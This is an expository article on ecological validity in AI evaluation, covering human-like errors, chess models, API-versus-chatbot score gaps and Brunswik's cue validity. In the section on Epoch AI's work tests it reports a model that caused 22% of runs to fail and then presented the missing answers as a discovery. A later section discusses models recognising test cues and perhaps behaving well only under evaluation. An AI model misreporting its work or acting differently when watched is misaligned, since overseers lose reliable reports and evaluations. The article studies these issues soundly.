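# Ecological validity in AI evaluation: agreement with human adaptive behaviour as a measure of success

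## Correct answers and human-like behaviour

Most evaluations of artificial intelligence count correct answers. Some researchers in cognitive science and machine learning propose instead to test a system in conditions like those of real life and see how closely its behaviour matches that of people in the same conditions. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how closely a test's setting, inputs and responses match the real situations to which its results should apply.

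An experiment with black silhouettes shows how correctness and likeness to people can come apart. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 vision models 80 pictures, each the filled-in outline of an object, and had every model assign one of sixteen names such as bear, truck or keyboard. Ten people had already named the same pictures in an earlier study. Two of the models tie exactly on correct answers. ViT-B/16, an image classifier, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, each got 61 of the 80 right, or 76%, a little above the people's average of 72%. (ViT-B/16 cannot answer in words, so the researchers compared its internal summary of each picture with a prototype of each class.)

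GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 gave the name that the ten people chose most often on 64 pictures, and ViT-B/16 did so on 53. GPT-5.5 therefore matched the most common human answer more often than the correct one, which can happen only if it sometimes made the same mistake that people commonly made. Athreya and Malladi also computed error consistency, which is 0 when two observers fail on the same pictures only as often as chance would produce given their accuracies, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures. Measured against the ten people, ViT-B/16 scored 0.22 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Two people score 0.49 with each other on average. Small differences between these scores mean little, because individual pairs of people range from 0.15 to 0.81 and there are only 80 pictures, but the difference between the two models is not small.

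Suppose a designer wants to know whether travellers will recognise a new airport sign, and tests it on a model instead of a panel of travellers. The two models are not interchangeable for this job, even though they rank equally on accuracy. Athreya and Malladi point out that vision models already screen designs and recommend how to draw charts on behalf of human viewers. Someone who only wants to sort pictures into folders can use either model.

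### What accuracy leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers. Usually its makers mark one answer to each item as correct, and the score is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's answer matches theirs. With $n$ items, system answers $r_i$ and correct answers $g_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i = g_i],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The simplest measure of agreement with people keeps this formula and puts $h_i$, the most common human answer, in place of $g_i$. Nothing changes on items where most people are right. The two scores can differ only through the items where the usual human answer is wrong.

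Accuracy is easy to measure and to compare between systems, but it doesn't show which items a system missed, what it answered instead, or how sure it was. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), who brought error consistency into the comparison of people with image-recognition networks, argued in *Beyond accuracy* that two systems can reach similar accuracy by very different strategies. The official answer is also not always the one people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave human participants items from nine benchmarks, and their answers matched the official label on only about 70% of trials.

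### Human-level, human-like and aligned

Ying and colleagues distinguish between human-level and human-like systems. A system is human-level at a task if it is as accurate as people, whatever method it uses. It is human-like if it resembles people in its answers, its errors, its uncertainty and the way its answers vary. A program that solved mathematics problems as reliably as a good student, but by methods no student uses, would be human-level without being human-like. A less accurate program could still be human-like if it hesitated and made mistakes where students do. Both terms describe behaviour and do not specify the internal processes that produce it.

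Chess illustrates the difference. Programs have outplayed the best people since 2005 at the latest, but they are easy to weaken. Chess sites do this by limiting how far ahead a program searches, so that ordinary players have a chance. To test whether this makes a program play like a person, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took 15 versions of Stockfish with different search depths and checked how often each one picked the move that a person of a given rating had made in an online game. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players of almost every strength, including fairly weak ones. Reducing the search depth made Stockfish's results more like those of weaker players without making its moves more like theirs.

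McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained their chess program, Maia, on human games to predict the move a person would play, good or bad. It predicted human moves much more accurately than Stockfish did. They trained nine versions, each on the games of players within a narrow range of skill, and each version predicted best for players near that level.

With language models, it also matters which kind of model is tested. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, for instance to follow instructions or to reason step by step towards correct answers. Most people use this post-trained kind, in products such as ChatGPT. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, note that the two stages have different targets. Next-word prediction favours whatever a person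 would have written, including mistakes, while post-training favours useful and correct responses. Making a model more correct does not necessarily make it more human-like, so a result for one kind of model may not apply to the other.

Binz and colleagues use "behavioural alignment" to mean the similarity between a model's behaviour and people's. This differs from the more familiar use of "alignment" in AI safety, which concerns whether a system complies with human preferences and values. A model that accurately reproduced people's dishonesty on their tax returns would be behaviourally aligned, but few would say it had good values. Conversely, a system that never lied under any pressure might serve human values well, though hardly anyone behaves that way. Kim (2018) makes the general point in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that the human behaviour a machine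 imitates may not be ethically correct, so imitation alone cannot ensure correct conduct.

Researchers often judge value alignment by comparing a model's outputs with people's. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that a match in a restricted test cannot show whether the model will stay aligned in other settings or only looks aligned in the test.

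### Two proposals in one

Ecologically valid, human-referenced evaluation combines two proposals, that tests should take place in realistic conditions and that scores should count agreement with human adaptive behaviour as success. Adaptive behaviour here means, roughly, what people do to reach their goals given their surroundings and their own limits. Ying and colleagues recommend both using realistic tasks and treating human answers as the standard, but as separate items in a list of five. Separating them seems right, since a person can accept either one and reject the other.

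The research group Epoch AI, for example, tests models on realistic work without assessing whether they resemble people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best two models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the standard for an employee. Grades in these tests depend on the quality of the work, so a model would not lose marks for planning a project in a way that would never occur to a person.

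The silhouette experiment is the opposite case, because it measures agreement with people on a task that hardly anyone does outside a laboratory. According to Geirhos and colleagues, who used the same human data, the ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked from the sixteen categories. Maia arguably meets both demands, at least for online chess. The positions come from games that people played against the clock and were trying to win, and the score is the share of their moves that the program predicts.

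The two claims are separable, so evidence for one does not by itself support the other. Showing that artificial tests mislead gives a reason to build better tests, but not to prefer human answers to correct ones. Likewise, a model that matches people on cut-out shapes may not match them on a busy street.

### Who wants a measure of human-likeness

Cognitive scientists have been interested in models that behave like humans for the longest time. They build computational models to explain how people perceive and decide, and since people make mistakes, a model that never makes any is a poor explanation of their behaviour. Ying and colleagues argue that people's errors and disagreements are useful data for this work because they reveal structure in how people process what they see and hear.

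A newer group uses language models in place of human subjects, as "silicon participants". *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) explains that the standard of proof depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A claim about people requires evidence that the model's responses correspond to theirs, but for a claim about the model itself, a departure from human behaviour is as informative as a match. Binz and colleagues list uses of the first, more ambitious kind: simulated patients for training psychiatrists, simulated students for designing curricula, and forecasts of how a population will respond to a proposed policy. A simulated student who makes no mistakes, or makes mistakes that no real student makes, would be useless for planning lessons.

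People who care only about correct answers can still depend on models behaving like humans, for example when they test customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, one language model acts as the agent and another plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They combined measures of conversational behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

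The simulators were too cooperative. They handed over complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. So the agent's success rate, which looks like a plain measure of competence, was too high because the customer was not human enough. (The real participants were playing a role from written instructions, so they too may have been easier to deal with than a traveller with a cancelled flight.)

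Designers of systems that work alongside people have a different reason to want human-like behaviour. Ying and colleagues argue that people find it easier to anticipate a partner who reasons in familiar ways, and need less effort to work out what it is doing. A simple device such as a thermostat can be predictable without being human-like, so the argument is stronger for systems with a wide range of possible actions, where a user cannot simply learn a rule. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg add a use in teaching. A program that can predict when a player of a certain strength is about to blunder could warn that player, but this requires a good model of human error.

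### High scores and hidden failures

Accuracy has never fully described a system, and what it leaves out matters more as scores rise. If two systems both score 97%, few errors remain to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues give further reasons why benchmark results and practical usefulness diverge: benchmark makers often calibrate their tests against earlier AI systems instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

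In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that high scores hide, using questions that people find easy. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and must count those with no steam rising from them. The team wrote questions that need no expertise and kept each question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed surface details but preserved the logic. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

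The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. They estimated it from six runs per question. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

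so one wrong answer in six is enough to cut that question's factor from 1 to a third. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by under 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 on the stricter measure.

Part of this drop is expected, since sixteen successes are harder to get than one. But if errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The observed 86% is far higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions, which a single accuracy figure doesn't identify.

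*Humanity's First Exam* is still a test of correctness, and it doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people, because no people took the sixteen-answer version. Four people tried the original question of each family once. Even after Kelly and colleagues dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four could solve, the four were right only 91% of the time on the remaining questions. The best models are therefore at or above human level in accuracy.

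People and models tended to find different kinds of question difficult. Across all 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). The 18 models, which answered only the questions that were kept, averaged 98% on the mathematical group and 83% on the visual group. Over 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models had almost no trouble with it. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Since the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories is comparable. That order could partly reflect how the team chose the questions, all of which they wrote to make models fail.

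## What makes a test ecologically valid

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s to help describe how people and animals learn facts that they cannot perceive directly. As Schmuckler explains in *Ecological Validity* (2026), an encyclopedia article on the history of the idea, Brunswik used the term for the relation between the information that reaches the senses and the object or fact in the world, and he treated this relation as a correlation. For example, a shopper can't taste a banana before buying it but can see its colour, which in most shops is a fairly good guide to ripeness, while the sticker on the peel is no guide. "Ecological validity" has since acquired the much broader meaning of likeness to real life, so "cue validity" is a less confusing name for Brunswik's idea.

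Suppose a shop has 100 bananas, of which 60 are ripe. Of the ripe ones 54 are yellow and 6 are green, and of the unripe ones 8 are yellow and 32 are green. For two yes-or-no properties the correlation is

$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of yellow and green bananas among the ripe ones, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers among the unripe ones. This gives $r = 0.71$ for colour. If half of the ripe bananas and half of the unripe ones have a sticker, the correlation for stickers is 0. Both values describe the shop rather than the shopper. They would be the same if every customer were colour-blind.

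Suppose a psychologist wants to know how well people judge ripeness. A traditional experiment varies each factor independently of the others, so the psychologist shows people 25 bananas of each kind: yellow and ripe, green and ripe, yellow and unripe, green and unripe. This separates the effect of colour from everything else, but it also reduces the cue validity of colour to 0. A shopper who calls every yellow banana ripe and every green one unripe is right about 86 of the 100 bananas in the shop but only 50 of the 100 in the experiment. The psychologist might conclude that the shopper judges ripeness no better than chance, when in fact the shopper's habit is sensible and the bananas in the experiment are unrepresentative of those in the shop.

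Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to draw the items at random from the environment in which people normally live, so that the items represent the population to which the experimenter wants to generalise. Representative design is a rule for building experiments, whereas cue validity is a property of an environment that a researcher can measure without running an experiment.

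### A disputed term

Over the following decades, many psychologists stopped distinguishing the two ideas and came to use "ecological validity" to mean whether a study's results apply to the real world. Much of the argument was about memory research. In 1978 Ulric Neisser complained that the field had relied on laboratory tests of recall and recognition, discovered little new and neglected questions of practical importance. Defenders of laboratory research replied, and according to Schmuckler the debate continued through the 1980s and 1990s.

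Critics including Kenneth Hammond (1998) and Holleman and colleagues (2020) objected that researchers were misusing Brunswik's term by confusing cue validity with representative design. The confusion matters because the two claims need different evidence. Showing that colour is a valid cue requires counting bananas in the shop, while showing that an experiment generalises requires evidence that its bananas are a fair sample. If one term covers both, a researcher can call a study ecologically valid because it took place in a real shop, even if the shelves held equal numbers of each kind of banana.

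Schmuckler accepts that a field needs a common vocabulary but doesn't think it has to keep to Brunswik's usage, since ideas change meaning as people discuss them. He is more concerned about researchers who use the label "as a checkbox", to approve their own work, or as "a cudgel" against other people's. Either use can lead them to reject good research just because it took place in a laboratory.

This is probably the more useful position for AI evaluation, since few people in the field mean Brunswik's correlation when they use the term. Brunswik's distinction is still worth keeping, because a benchmark can look realistic, with plausible names and genuine documents, and still contain a mix of cases that no user would encounter.

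### Setting, stimuli and responses

Schmuckler recommends judging a study's setting, stimuli and recorded responses separately, each in light of the theory in question, rather than passing or failing the study as a whole. In a study of childhood aggression, the setting might be a school yard during free play, the stimuli the exchanges that lead up to a fight, and the response an actual blow. A study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. For example, children in a laboratory could watch a film of a real quarrel and then press a button.

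*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scheme to language models. It distinguishes the content given to the model, the task it performs and the context of the interaction. These correspond roughly to stimuli, responses and setting, although "task" is somewhat broader than "response".

A company might want to use a chatbot's scores on medical exam questions to predict how the chatbot will deal with patients.

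| Dimension | Exam question bank | Patient typing to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, or context | A script submits each question separately, straight to the model | A worried person types on a phone, into a product with its own hidden instructions and perhaps a memory of earlier chats |
| Stimuli, or content | A tidy paragraph gives age, symptoms, history and test results | "chest feels weird since yesterday, probably nothing??" |
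| Responses, or task | Choose one of five diagnoses | Ask what is missing, judge how urgent the case is, and explain what to do |

The company could improve any row without changing the others. For example, it could rewrite the exam questions the way a nervous patient would ask them and keep the five answer options, or keep the tidy paragraphs and ask for a reply in plain words.

The table leaves out two differences between exam questions and patients' messages, which Brunswik's ideas of cue validity and representative design describe. Exam writers usually include details for a reason. If a question mentions a recent trip to the tropics, the answer is quite likely to be a tropical disease, so travel has high cue validity in the question bank. Patients mention holidays for all sorts of reasons, and most of those who do don't have a tropical disease. A model that has learned to rely on travel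 as a cue may do well in the exam but needlessly alarm many patients who have colds. Representative design would require a random sample of the messages patients actually send, including the many routine ones about repeat prescriptions, whereas an exam contains a large share of rare and instructive diseases.

Wang and colleagues say that benchmark makers have worked more on content and task than on context. Some benchmarks now use questions from real users, and tests such as τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, set tasks that resemble practical work. Few researchers had tested what happens when the questions stay the same and only the surroundings change.

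### The same questions in an API and a chatbot

Researchers usually test a language model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. The public mostly uses chatbots, where other software sits between the person and the model. This software adds hidden instructions and may filter the answer, search the web or retrieve earlier conversations.

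Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions through the chatbot and the API to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six on general knowledge and reasoning and three on social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. The team asked every question five times by each route. They opened a fresh browser and a new chat each time, with memory and personalisation switched off. They submitted the chatbot and API versions within seconds of each other, in case a company updated its model in between.

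All seven systems did worse as chatbots than through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost the most, 4.6 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking lost the least, 1.9 points. The average difference was 3.4 points. A difference of this size is about the same as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The chatbots' answers were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

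Some individual differences were much larger than the average. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot than through the API on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on the sycophancy test, which uses posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a version in which the moral situation is reversed, and a system loses marks if it takes the writer's side in both. For some other combinations of system and benchmark, the chatbot scored higher than the API.

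The rankings changed too. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark once for each route. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a factual benchmark where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. API scores on MMLU would therefore have been very little help in picking the best of these chatbots.

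The team gave the API the chatbots' hidden instructions, which had leaked or been published by the companies. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbot's but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. For the five systems with known instructions, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how randomly the model chose its words made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how long it reasoned had a modest effect in only one case.

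The cause therefore remains unknown. Part of it may be that the two routes sometimes led to different models, since companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chatbot. The experiment also made the chatbots plainer than the ones people use by removing memory, personalisation and, where possible, web search, and it still used ordinary benchmark questions. A study with real conversations might find a larger or smaller gap.

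This comparison included no human answers, so it can't show whether models resemble people more in the API or in the chatbot. But a score for agreement with people depends on the same kind of output as a score for accuracy, so it may also differ between the two. A claim that ChatGPT judges moral dilemmas as people do should be based on tests of ChatGPT itself, not only of the model behind it.

### Realistic images and human errors

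Realistic stimuli can make a model's behaviour more human-like, at least in tests of visual memory. Neuroscientists often study memory and decision-making with small neural networks. They usually give these networks a list of numbers encoding a picture's contents instead of the picture itself. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked whether this shortcut affects how closely the networks' behaviour matches people's.

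The stimuli were 5,760 images of objects, such as cars, fruits and faces, against natural backgrounds. In the simplest task, an observer sees two images in turn and says whether they match in category, in the particular object shown or in position. Harder tasks interleave two such comparisons, or make one depend on the result of the other. The team trained some networks on the images after processing them with a vision model pretrained on a large collection of pictures. Other networks received a symbolic description of the object's category, identity, place on a three-by-three grid, rotation and size. Twenty people did each of 12 tasks online, with images that the networks had not seen in training.

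Bai and colleagues measured agreement by correlating how often people got each trial right with the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The correlation is high if the network tends to do badly on the same trials as people do. Networks with symbolic input could reach at least 93% accuracy on new images, compared with 70% to 81% for those with image input. Comparing the fully trained networks might have lowered the symbolic networks' agreement scores simply because they were too accurate, so the team used versions of them from earlier in training, when their accuracy was about 80%.

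The networks that received images agreed with people more than the symbolic networks did, by 0.199 on average (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.229). The difference held for all five network designs and in all 18 task conditions. In one condition, which asked only whether two objects had appeared in the same place, every symbolic network had zero agreement with people. This makes sense if people's mistakes come from positions that are hard to tell apart, because the symbolic description gives the position directly.

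In a further experiment, the team trained the memory part of a network on symbols, froze it, and then retrained only the connections into and out of it on images. This hybrid agreed with people almost as well as a network trained on images throughout (0.446 against 0.452). The reverse hybrid, which received symbols but had a memory trained on images, reached only 0.138. So the human-like errors depended mainly on the network's input during the test. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because the symbolic code for identity makes any two cars equally different, however alike they look, so a network that receives it cannot confuse the pairs that people tend to confuse.

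Even with images, the best networks reached only 64% of the agreement that groups of people showed with one another. Realism may not explain all of the improvement. The image networks used a pretrained vision model, and when the team replaced it with an untrained one, the networks barely learned the tasks. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of using images from that of pretraining on many of them.

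It also changed only one of Schmuckler's dimensions. The setting and the response stayed as artificial as before, since people rarely have to press a button to indicate whether the second car in a sequence was the same as the first. Only the match between the network's input and the input of the people it was supposed to resemble improved. This is less realistic than testing on a busy street, but researchers can do it fairly easily.

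### Tests drawn from real work

A more ambitious approach is to take the tasks from real life. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, is one of the best-known attempts. It starts from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and covers most of the listed activities for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the economy. Professionals from those occupations supplied tasks based on their own work. This comes closer to representative design than most benchmarks do, because it begins with a description of the environment rather than convenient questions. But covering most activities is different from sampling them in proportion to how often they occur.

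*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to come with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean a system could do the whole job. Before they can begin, workers often have to find out what the task is and which of forty documents matters.

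The work tests at Epoch AI require a model to gather its own context and use tools. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round as 11 tasks for six models. Hong and colleagues report failures that a question bank could hardly reveal. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

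Epoch AI also publishes a general index based on conventional benchmarks, so the two kinds of test can be compared. It calculates the index from a model's results on many benchmarks, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty statistically from the results of models that took several of them. The scale has no upper limit, and GPT-5 is set at 150 as a reference point. In the November round of work tests, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard for human work on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the index. The results disagreed less in October, when Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra in joint first place on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models had the same average on the work tasks.

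The index alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer one of the November models for this kind of work. It's less clear how far the 17 points apply elsewhere, because the tasks are few, they come from a single research organisation, and people graded the results by hand. In Brunswik's terms, the tasks represent Epoch AI's work, so a law firm or a hospital would have to sample tasks from its own.

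The tasks are a biased sample even of Epoch AI's own work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and the staff now partly automate it. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but the remaining tasks are harder than the staff's actual work, so the average score doesn't estimate how much of the organisation's work a model could take over.

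The work tests could be used to study human-likeness, though they do not measure it themselves. A researcher could give employees the same assignments, record where they hesitate, what they check and what they get wrong, and compare this with what the models do.

### What is natural for a machine

It makes little sense to call an AI test ecologically valid without saying for which use. Psychologists can usually say what people's normal surroundings are, but a language model has no single equivalent. One company puts it in a chatbot, another in a program that sorts insurance claims, and a third in a tool for writing code. The insurance company connects its software through the API, so for that company the API test in Wang and colleagues' experiment is realistic and the public chatbot test is artificial.

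When people serve as the standard, a further complication is that they and the system may naturally do a task in different ways. An insurance clerk reads a claim on a screen and can ask a colleague at the next desk. A model may receive the same claim as text, together with two hundred pages of policy rules that no clerk would read in one go. If the researcher removes the rules to make the comparison fair, the test no longer resembles the model's job. If the researcher keeps them, a difference in the answers may come from a difference in information. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the researcher wants to measure how alike the two are in the same situation or how alike their decisions will be in practice. *Pixels over Symbols* shows how much such differences can matter, because its symbolic networks had the same task as people but a different view of it.

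Models may also notice cues, in Brunswik's sense, that a situation is a test. Exam-style formatting, an invented company with a bland name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat may be much more common in tests than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can use such cues. They assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate the probability that each came from a test. When a random test transcript was compared with a random real one, the estimate from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, was higher for the test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

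Newer models may well be better at recognising tests. However, the result does not show that the models behaved differently once they had recognised one. For some abilities, such as solving equations, this would hardly matter, because a model that recognises a test still has to solve the problem. Recognition is more worrying where the right behaviour is easy but a model may tend to do something else, as with honesty, caution or flattery, because the model could then behave well only in tests.

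People also know when they are in an experiment, and may be more careful or more generous as a result. A model that recognises a test might therefore agree closely with a human volunteer, even though neither behaves the way they would outside the test. Disguising the test better addresses only the model's behaviour. The more direct solution is to collect both human and model behaviour from ordinary use, as the chess program Maia's makers did with moves from online games.

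### Realism and control

The main drawback of realistic tests is a loss of control. When GPT-6.2 Astra falls 17 points behind on a set of office tasks, nobody can tell from the score whether the problem was reading the instructions, finding the files, planning or taste. An artificial test can vary one thing and hold everything else constant. Bai and colleagues traced human-like errors to the input by swapping the parts of a network one at a time, a method that can't be applied to a realistic task such as an afternoon's work at a research institute.

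Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue for more realistic experiments but acknowledge two problems with natural data. Difficult cases may be rare, so a good average can hide serious failures. A chatbot could answer thousands of ordinary medical messages well and still miss the few that describe a stroke. Natural features also tend to occur together, so a system that recognises cats in photographs could be using either their shape or their fur.

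Their solution is to start from rich, natural material and alter it in a controlled way. Their main example is a 2018 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues used image-processing software to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied on texture more than people did, even though both performed similarly on unaltered photographs. In Brunswik's terms, texture is a valid cue in ImageNet, so a model that uses it has adapted to its own environment. The difference from people becomes visible only when someone breaks the correlation between shape and texture.

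Games offer another way to combine the two. Carvalho and Lampinen describe an experiment on planning in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that generates a large and varied world for each player. The researchers let the maps vary but fixed the possible paths and the positions of the goals, so that competing theories predicted different choices. Earlier studies had used worlds of around 13 locations, where working out a route takes so little time that a person who does it on the spot looks the same as one who rehearsed it beforehand and remembers the result. The experimenters needed a richer setting to tell the theories apart.

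People and animals also seem to behave differently when a task is more natural. Carvalho and Lampinen cite a study in which people who searched for objects in a simulated home later remembered them better than people who had been told to memorise them. In another, mice learned a maze with 63 junctions within hours and needed only about ten rewards to find an efficient path, whereas mice in a standard two-choice task take about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy. The two mouse tasks differ in many ways besides naturalness, so the contrast doesn't isolate its effect, but it does make the two-choice task a risky measure of how fast mice can learn. An AI system that learned as slowly as mice do in that task would match behaviour that mice show mainly in laboratories.

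Carvalho and Lampinen still recommend using simple experiments to develop a theory or model, and then checking that it works as the setting becomes more natural. They also give a statistical reason to vary the setting. An experiment in one setting estimates the effect a change has there, and that effect may be peculiar to the setting. Trying the same change across many settings gives an average effect that better predicts what will happen in a new one.

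Brunswik's requirement still applies, because altered stimuli are not a representative sample. Photographers don't encounter cats with elephant skin, and a model's score on such pictures does not predict its score on holiday photos. Altered pictures show which cue a system uses, but a random sample of ordinary pictures is needed to show how often that matters. For the medical chatbot, a company could draw a few hundred real messages at random, have doctors answer them, and then make copies that differ in one respect, such as spelling, the order of the symptoms or a passing mention of a holiday. It could use the originals to estimate how the chatbot compares with doctors on a normal day, and the copies to check whether mentioning a holiday changes the chatbot's advice but not the doctors'.

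## What makes behaviour adaptive

Behaviour is adaptive when it serves people's goals, given the structure of their environment and their own limits. Drivers slow down in fog, and many also glance at a phone when it buzzes, but only slowing down helps them arrive safely. A driving system that copied both habits would closely match human behaviour, yet under this criterion only its slowing down would count towards success.

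To apply this definition, a researcher has to specify the goal, the environment and the limits. Four theories of decision-making specify these differently.

### Goals, environments and limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, introduced bounded rationality in the 1950s. He pointed out that people rarely have the time, information or computing power to find the best available option, although classical economics assumed that they find it. Someone looking for a flat can't view every flat in the city and rank them all, but she can take the first one that is under a certain rent and within half an hour of her work. Simon called this satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

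In rational analysis, which John Anderson developed around 1990, a researcher states what people are trying to achieve and what their environment is like, works out the best behaviour under those assumptions, and compares it with what people do. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this method to forgetting. They counted words in newspaper headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The probability fell in roughly the way that human memory fades with time. On this view, forgetting keeps the most useful information easy to recall.

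Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their collaborators study heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, and call a heuristic ecologically rational in environments where it works well. For example, a person who has heard of only one of two foreign cities can guess that it is the larger one, and will usually be right because newspapers mention large cities more often. The same rule would not help them guess which city is further north.

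An ordinary test can misjudge adaptive behaviour. Bullock and Todd (1999), in *Made to Measure*, imagine students who ask a professor which of two university job offers to accept. One professor gives the right answer for 80% of all possible pairs of universities and a colleague for 70%, but the colleague may still be the better adviser. Suppose there are ten possible pairs, and the first professor errs on two that make up 60% of real decisions, while the colleague errs on three that make up 10%. The first professor is then right in 40% of real cases and the colleague in 90%. A benchmark that included each pair once would wrongly rank the first professor higher.

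Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, combines Simon's limits with Anderson's search for the best behaviour. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as "optimality under constraints". The best way of deciding, $\pi^*$, is the one with the largest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of the time and effort it takes:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \text{cost}(\pi)\big).$$

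If viewing five more flats would save the flat-hunter £200 on average but take two afternoons, she should stop when two afternoons are worth more than £200 to her.

*R^3-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models make such trade-offs. It gives them contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one computation budget for all six. Five of six leading models covered more than half the problems, but only one updated its strategy in a resource-rational way more than half the time.

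If good behaviour depends on an agent's limits, as these theories hold, two agents with the same goal in the same environment should behave differently when their limits differ. A person who forgets most of a long list has good reason to use a rule that needs only the last few items, while a language model with the whole list in its input does not. This makes the criterion harder to apply, because a model that departs from human behaviour may be failing to adapt or may be adapting to different limits.

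### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judgments. Coherence means that a person's judgments fit together according to logic and probability, and correspondence means that they fit the facts. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain for the same day is incoherent. Another who forecasts a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of dry weather every day, in a city where it rains half the time, is coherent, but the forecasts fit the facts poorly and are nearly useless.

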